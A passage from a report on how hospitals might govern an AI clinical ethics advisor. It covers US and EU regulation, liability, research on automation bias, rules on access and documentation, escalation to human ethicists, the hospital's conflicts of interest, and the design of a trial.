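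These conditions probably don't apply to some ethics advice. Telling Ray's resident that Carol can't sign the consent form doesn't diagnose or treat anything. Advice to stop Irene's ventilator is closer to a treatment recommendation, even if the reasons for it are moral.

Where the conditions matter, they favor an options map. FDA accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, as support for a clinician's judgment, but software that issues a specific directive fails the third condition. If only one option is clinically appropriate, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends it alone and otherwise qualifies. ASBH's rule on recommendations is similar, but its test is whether an option is ethically acceptable. Dialysis may be clinically appropriate for a woman who has refused it. A verdict against forcing it on her rests on her refusal, and it is unclear how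 FDA would classify such a verdict.

Urgent advice is harder to keep outside the device rules. FDA doesn't think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. A small hospital may want the advisor most for such decisions, for example on a Saturday night.

Opening the advisor to families also changes its regulatory status. According to Innolitics' transcript, software that gives patients or caregivers recommendations of this kind meets the definition of a device, although under other policies FDA does not enforce device requirements for some lower-risk products. A supplier that sold a tool for staff should therefore get regulatory advice before a hospital gives Denise a login. It is also unclear whether a preference predictor built from a patient's emails meets the second condition, since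 jokes to a friend may not be "medical information".

### Civil rights and privacy

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies much more clearly to ethics advice. It bars discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly all US hospitals. eCFR's *§ 92.4 Definitions* defines a "patient care decision support tool" as any tool, automated or not, that such an organization uses to support clinical decision-making. An AI advisor used for advice about a ventilator meets that definition, whatever its supplier calls it.

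AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the rule that applies here. A hospital must not discriminate through these tools, and it must make reasonable efforts to identify those whose inputs measure a protected trait and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk took effect on May 1, 2025, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). Its first example is a triage flowchart that screens out disabled patients without assessing them individually, which is close to ethics advice.

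An advisor that reads free text has no separate field for age, but the text about Irene's mother will include that she is 97. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as an input that "measures" age, but the general ban on discrimination applies either way.

The Office for Civil Rights judges a hospital's efforts case by case. It may consider the hospital's size, whether the hospital customized the tool, whether it has a process for evaluating tools, and what information about bias was available. If published results showed that a model disfavored 90-year-olds with the same prognosis as younger patients, a hospital that used the model would have a weak claim that it didn't know about the bias. Suggested precautions include auditing tools in real use, giving staff authority to override them, and telling patients about tools that pose a known risk.

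A federal court struck down parts of the wider rule in October 2025, but only to the extent that they expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the section on decision tools. The rest of the rule remains in force.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs identifiable patient information whether a hospital's question is clinical or ethical. Before staff enter a case into an outside supplier's system, the hospital normally needs a contract that requires the supplier to protect the data. A nurse who pastes the case into her personal chatbot account has no such contract, and deleting the patient's name may not be enough to make the information unidentifiable.

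HIPAA doesn't stop Denise from telling a chatbot about her mother, and it usually doesn't bind the company that receives the information. A California law summarized by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) goes further and holds some consumer software businesses to the same confidentiality standards as health care providers. It covers products designed to maintain medical information for purposes such as managing a condition. A chatbot feature that stores linked medical records seems more likely to qualify than an ordinary conversation.

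### Disclosure laws in California and Texas

AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024) reproduces a law on messages that hospitals and clinics create with generative AI. A message to a patient about his health must carry a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The hospital can omit the notice and instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. Many ethics consultants are nurses or physicians, but review by a chaplain or a philosopher without a license wouldn't count. The statute refers to patients, so it's less certain that it applies to a message for Leo's parents or Irene's children.

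California also restricts how an advisor may be presented. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* describes a law, operative since January 2026, meant to keep AI from misleading consumers about health care. It applies to terms and design features that imply a licensed professional is giving the advice. Naming the advisor "Nurse Grace" would risk violating the law. "Ethicist" is not a licensed title, so the law may not forbid it, but a frightened relative could still think the advisor is a person.

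Two Texas laws on AI disclosure overlap. One, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, requires a provider to notify the patient or her personal representative if an AI system is used "in relation to health care service or treatment." The provider must do so by the day the service starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. But the notice must say that the person is interacting with AI, which doesn't describe a patient whose doctor privately consults an advisor. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* takes the narrower view that the duty arises when patients interact with AI. The law firm AGG's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* reads the duty more broadly.

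The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* covers practitioners who use AI for "diagnostic purposes," which it defines to include recommending a course of treatment from the patient's record. They must tell their patients that they use AI and review every record it creates. The definition plausibly covers advice to stop a ventilator but plausibly not advice about which sibling decides. Given this doubt, disclosing every use is simpler than having a night nurse decide which statute applies. The law also requires electronic health records to stay physically in the United States, so a Texas hospital should ask where its supplier keeps the logs.

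### The EU's delayed rules

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the medical technology industry sought a separate route for its products but didn't get one.

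An ethics advisor that recommends treatment could fall under Annex I of the EU AI Act if EU device law treats it as a medical device that needs outside assessment. One that only explains who may decide probably wouldn't. The act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so being based in the US doesn't exempt a supplier.

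Some duties already apply. Systems that talk directly with people must make clear that they are AI, unless that is obvious. Hospitals must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. This duty is weaker than the original one, which required them to ensure that understanding.

The table compares how these rules treat an advisor that only staff use and one that relatives can also use.

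| Rule | Staff-only advisor | Advisor open to relatives |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Probably don't apply to non-urgent options with reasons a clinician can check | Likely to apply if it recommends treatment, though FDA may not enforce them |
| Section 1557 | Applies | Probably applies, since surrogates' decisions direct care |
| HIPAA | Applies | Applies to the hospital's tool, but usually not to a chatbot a relative finds herself |
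| California notice | Applies if unreviewed text about his health goes to the patient | Clear for patients, doubtful for relatives |
| Texas notices | Likely for treatment recommendations, otherwise doubtful | Clearer, because the relative interacts with the AI |
| EU high-risk duties | Not yet in force, and depend on the tool's purpose | Same |

### Who may be liable

Ethics consultants only advise, so a physician who follows bad advice usually remains responsible for her own decision. US courts ask whether she acted as a reasonable physician would. If she amputated Ray's foot despite a valid refusal, the advisor's recommendation would be a poor defense, because physicians are supposed to know that they must respect such refusals. The hospital could share liability for its employee's conduct, or for choosing and supervising the tool carelessly. The patient might also sue the supplier, though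 US courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product.

A physician who ignores the advisor's advice also takes a legal risk. If the advisor correctly warned that Ray's refusal was binding, the log would show that the physician had been told. Rejecting one plan on an options map is much less risky, because the advisor lists the plans there without recommending any.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose patient had been harmed after AI advice about a drug dose. Participants judged the physician less liable for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give nonstandard care did not similarly reduce the physician's perceived liability. The study concerned drug doses and mock jurors, but it suggests that a cautious physician may see agreeing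 with the AI as legally safer.

Legal protections for ethics committees don't clearly extend to AI advisors. New York, for example, shields people who serve on or advise an ethics review committee from liability for reasonable acts in good faith, but a program isn't a person, and a doctor who consults only the program hasn't consulted the committee. Families can't sue under Texas's AI act. The state attorney general is its main enforcer and must first allow 60 days to fix a violation. The EU's new product liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026. No reported US decision seems to have settled who is liable when AI ethics advice is wrong.

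### Whether people follow AI moral advice

In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave 767 US participants a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, with advice from ChatGPT that argued for or against the sacrifice. Participants' judgments moved toward the advice, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgment without the advice. Asking a doctor whether the advisor influenced her is therefore not a reliable check.

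In *People Expect Artificial Moral Advisors to Be More Utilitarian and Distrust Utilitarian Moral Advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) found that members of the public judging hypothetical dilemmas trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones. People may still follow advice from a source they say they distrust.

Direct evidence on how clinicians respond to moral advice is scarce, but there is good evidence on how they respond to diagnostic advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomized 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85%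 for the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

Experience only partly protects readers from being misled by wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the rating was wrong instead of right, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

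These results could overstate or understate the risk in ethics. Clinicians may resist a machine's moral advice more than its reading of a scan, because they have moral convictions of their own. But a missed tumor eventually shows up, whereas if a family stops a ventilator after one-sided advice, no later test will show that the patient would have wanted to continue.

### Why a signature is not enough

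Hospitals often promise that a person will review everything the AI produces. FDA's guidance explains why this review can fail. People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, which the guidance calls automation bias, and this can lead to errors of commission or omission. A doctor makes an error of commission if she follows a wrong verdict, and an error of omission if she never asks about Irene's son because the advisor's draft didn't mention him. The omission is harder to catch by reading the draft, since nothing in it looks wrong.

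Reviewers also adjust to how good the tool seems. If e is the share of answers with a serious error and c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, the share of answers that get through with an error is

e × (1 − c).

As an invented example, suppose an early advisor errs in 10% of its answers and wary reviewers catch 70% of the errors, so 3% of answers get through with an error. A better model errs in only 4% of its answers, but reviewers who have come to trust it catch just 25% of the errors, so the share that gets through is still 3% (0.04 × 0.75). A hospital that tracks only the model's accuracy would not see that weaker review had cancelled out the improvement.

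A better arrangement gives the reviewer something to compare with the draft. Before opening the advisor's answer to a contested question, she could write two or three lines on who decides, what is missing and which options she sees. She should also get at least one fact from outside the draft, usually by talking with the patient or a relative. The hospital can measure c by including drafts with known errors in training exercises, but it should never use such drafts in a live case.

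### What physicians think

Some physicians already worry about this. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 200 German anesthesiologists and 200 internists about a hypothetical program that predicts what incapacitated patients would want. The physicians answered on five-point scales and then described the program's opportunities and risks in their own words.

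The physicians were hesitant but didn't reject the idea. The benefits they named most often were speed (122 physicians) and objectivity or less bias (88). Only three saw no risks. The most common fear, shared by 146, was that decisions would lose their humanity, while 55 feared over-reliance, particularly by inexperienced doctors, and 46 feared wrong predictions. One physician pointed out that healthy people often can't imagine living with a disability that disabled people find compatible with a good life.

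The physicians viewed human ethics support more favorably. About 82% had access to it, and nearly 92% of those without access saw a need for it. Physicians who cared more about explanations for the computer's predictions were slightly less willing to accept the program (ρ = −0.14, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The participants came from an online panel, and the program only predicted preferences, so the survey doesn't show how doctors would respond to an advisor that sets out options and reasons.

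Professional bodies have begun to set expectations. *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026), from the American College of Physicians, announced a position paper in August built on three guideposts: rationality, self-governance and competence. The college wants AI to augment clinical decisions while preserving physicians' judgment and supporting their relationships with patients. An advisor fits that aim when it helps a doctor prepare for a talk with Irene's children rather than replacing the talk. The guideposts are broad, so a hospital still needs specific rules that a nurse can apply on a night shift.

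### Who may ask, and what families hear

The procedure proposed in this and the next two parts starts with access. It builds on the legal duties and consultation standards, but no hospital has yet shown that it works.

| User | What the advisor may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicist | Work from the chart, test her reasoning, state a leaning | She records her own view first in contested cases |
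| Treating clinician | Explain who decides, ask for missing facts, set out options | The ethics service gets a notice of each identified case |
| Patient | Explain options and help prepare questions | A team member follows up the same day |
| Surrogate | Explain her role and help describe the patient's values | It uses chart information only if she is entitled to it |
| Other relatives | Explain the process and take their account | It reveals nothing from the chart without permission |
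| Billing and bed-management staff | Nothing about individual patients | No exceptions |

The notice in the second row deals with curbside requests. A clinician can get quick help, and an ethicist learns of the case in time to act. She might read the exchange the next working day and call the ward if the clinician's account seems to leave someone out.

Patients and families should hear about the advisor early, from a person, and again in writing. The notice might read:

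> The team sometimes uses an AI system to help think through difficult decisions about care. It can list options and point out missing information. It doesn't make decisions, and it can be wrong. The team would like to use it in your mother's case. You can ask to see what it wrote, correct anything it got wrong about her, or talk with a human ethicist instead. Saying no won't affect her care.

The offer in the last two sentences goes beyond what the US laws described above require. Paul may distrust a machine that his sister consulted first, and the offer lets him take part without having to argue about software.

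### What goes into the chart

An entry should record the question, the facts the advisor had, the kind of response it gave, who checked that response, and what the team decided and why, whether or not the team followed the advice. An entry about Irene might read: "AI advisor used Tuesday. Listed three options, recommended none. Dr. Osei confirmed the prognosis with neurology and spoke with both children. The draft omitted the son's recollection; corrected." The hospital should keep the full exchange, with the model's version and the hospital's instructions, in a separate secure log for as long as it keeps other consultation records.

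Relatives' confidences need more care than they usually get. A surrogate can often read the patient's record, so if the advisor copies Paul's remark about his sister's debts into Irene's chart, Denise may see it. Texas's S.B. 1188 creates a similar problem for adolescents, because it requires that parents be able to see a minor's complete electronic record immediately unless another law or a court order restricts access. Before a 17-year-old tells the advisor privately why she doesn't want more chemotherapy, she should know who could read her answer.

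### Cases for a human, objections and incidents

Some cases should go to a human ethicist regardless of how good the advisor's answer looks:

- Someone proposes treating a patient who objects, or assessors disagree about his capacity.
- Surrogates disagree, or someone suspects that one of them is acting under pressure or for money.
- Staff want to refuse life-sustaining treatment that a surrogate requests.
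- The patient lacks capacity and has nobody to speak for her.
- A minor refuses treatment that would probably save her life.
- The patient or a person involved in the decision objects to the use of AI.

A hospital without an ethicist can't meet the commitments in this list on its own. It could share an on-call ethicist with other hospitals, by phone or video. It should arrange this before it buys the software, so that an ethicist is available when the advisor refers people to one.

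Anyone whose interests the advice affects should be able to contest it without having to show that it was wrong. Paul could tell any staff member that the account of his mother is inaccurate. The team would add his correction, run the case again, and show him both answers. If he still objects, an ethicist who hasn't used the advisor on the case would speak with him, within a day if a decision is near, and reach her own view. The team should postpone irreversible steps until then, unless waiting would keep a patient on treatment she has validly refused. Paul would keep his right to go to the ethics committee or a court.

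Suppose the advisor relies on Ray's "take it off" from Monday night, misses his refusal on Tuesday, and tells a night doctor that Ray has consented. The surgeon notices the mistake before the operation. The hospital should treat this as a serious incident even though nobody was hurt. That morning it would save the log, tell Ray, and switch off advice on consent until someone finds the cause. Then it would search earlier answers for the same fault, which may have gone unnoticed with other patients. The review should also ask why the night doctor didn't check the chart. If the software is a medical device and contributes to a death or serious injury, federal law requires US hospitals to report it within ten working days.

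Complaints will reveal only some errors, because a family that received a lopsided options map may never know it. A reviewer from outside the service should therefore read a random sample of exchanges each month, including ones where everyone seemed content.

### The hospital's own interests

The hospital writes the advisor's instructions, chooses its documents and decides when the advisor defers, and each of these choices can affect the hospital's income or legal risk. When a patient stays for months, a hospital that receives a fixed sum per admission loses money, while one paid by the day may gain. Fear of a lawsuit may push a hospital to continue treatment that a patient didn't want, even when doing so loses money, because it expects a bigger claim for a death than for an extra month on a ventilator.

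An administrator could steer the advisor toward saving money without explicitly ordering it to. They could add the instruction "raise the burdens of prolonged intensive care early," which sounds compassionate, or "don't discuss legal disputes," which sounds prudent. With both in place, a patient's wife in Texas would hear more reasons to agree with the doctors and get no warning that her 25 days had started.

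In 2020 Practice Fusion, a US supplier of electronic health records, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. It had taken money from an opioid company in return for designing decision-support alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. An ethics advisor is open to similar but less obvious influence, because its users can't see the instructions behind its advice.

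The ethics committee should include former patients and people from outside the hospital, and it should control the advisor's instructions. Finance and legal staff could comment on the instructions in writing but not approve them. The hospital should publish the instructions and a dated list of changes, so that auditors can run the same cases with and without the hospital's own wording. If that wording makes the advisor mention stopping treatment twice as often for patients with long stays, the committee should ask for a medical reason or remove the wording. No bonus or part of the supplier's fee should depend on shorter stays or fewer complaints.

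Saving money can be a legitimate motive. A hospital may reasonably refuse to buy an expensive tool of little use, and a community may need to ration scarce beds. Whoever sets these limits should set them openly and apply them to everyone, not build them into advice about what Irene would have wanted.

### A trial that could show benefit

The best precedent is *Effect of Ethics Consultations on Nonbeneficial Life-Sustaining Treatments in the Intensive Care Setting*, by Schneiderman, Gilmer and colleagues (2003). In this trial, researchers enrolled patients at seven US hospitals because of conflicts over treatment and randomly assigned them to an offer of ethics consultation or to usual care.

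Mortality didn't differ between the groups. Among patients who died in the hospital, those in the consultation group spent an average of 2.95 fewer days there, 1.44 fewer in intensive care and 1.7 fewer on a ventilator. Of the staff, patients and surrogates interviewed, 87% thought the consultations had helped.

Those results are encouraging for a service that many had thought impossible to test. But the main comparison included only patients who died, and their treatment was classed as nonbeneficial in hindsight. A patient who wanted every chance to live longer might have thought those three days worth having. Consultants may have shortened stays by helping families decide sooner or by nudging them toward stopping treatment, and we can't tell which from length of stay. Everyone also knew which patients had been offered a consultation, which could have affected both the care and the satisfaction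 ratings.

A trial of the AI advisor should randomize whole hospitals rather than individual patients, because a doctor who learns from the advisor in one case will use what she learned in others. It should concentrate on hospitals with little or no ethics service. Both groups would get an on-call human ethicist, and one would also get the advisor. If the comparison group had no ethicist, a good result might only show that any advice is better than none. This design tests the advisor as an addition to human help, so the results couldn't justify replacing the ethicist.

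Research staff from outside the hospitals should find cases the same way at every hospital, such as by interviewing the team and family of each patient who has been on a ventilator for five days. If the trial counted only cases that somebody brought to the advisor, it might include easier cases in one group than in the other.

The main outcome could be a serious failure in how the decision was made. A panel would read each file, with any mention of AI removed, and look for these failures:

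- The wrong person decided.
- Nobody asked a patient who could have answered.
- The decision-maker never heard of an acceptable option.
- The plan contradicted the patient's known wishes without a good reason.
- A decision waited more than two days for no medical or family reason.

The panel wouldn't judge whether stopping or continuing treatment was right, so neither choice would count as a success in the trial. Researchers would still report mortality and days in intensive care, but wouldn't use either to measure success. They should also interview surrogates six months later, count referrals to the ethicist, and compare results by race, age, disability and language.

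Suppose 40% of cases in the comparison group have a serious failure, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 28%. They would need about 241 cases per group if the cases were independent. Cases from one hospital tend to resemble each other, so the number has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases per hospital and ρ measures the resemblance. With 12 cases per hospital and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.55. The trial then needs about 374 cases per group, or 32 hospitals in each. At a hospital that sees four consultations a year, 12 requested cases would take three years, which is another reason to go looking for cases.

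Two smaller studies should come first. In one, the advisor would answer real cases without the treating team seeing its answers, and ethicists would check those answers for dangerous errors. In the other, clinicians would work through simulated cases containing planted mistakes, and half of them would write down their own view before seeing the advice. If writing first doesn't reduce the number of mistakes they accept, the hospitals need a different safeguard before they involve any family.

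An independent board should be able to stop the main trial if the advisor contributes to treating patients despite their valid refusals, or to ending treatment that patients wanted. The board should also review large and small hospitals separately, because an average over both would hide differences between them. The advisor could prevent failures at a small hospital where the last consultation was eleven months ago, but cause new ones at a large hospital where an experienced ethicist starts trusting its drafts.
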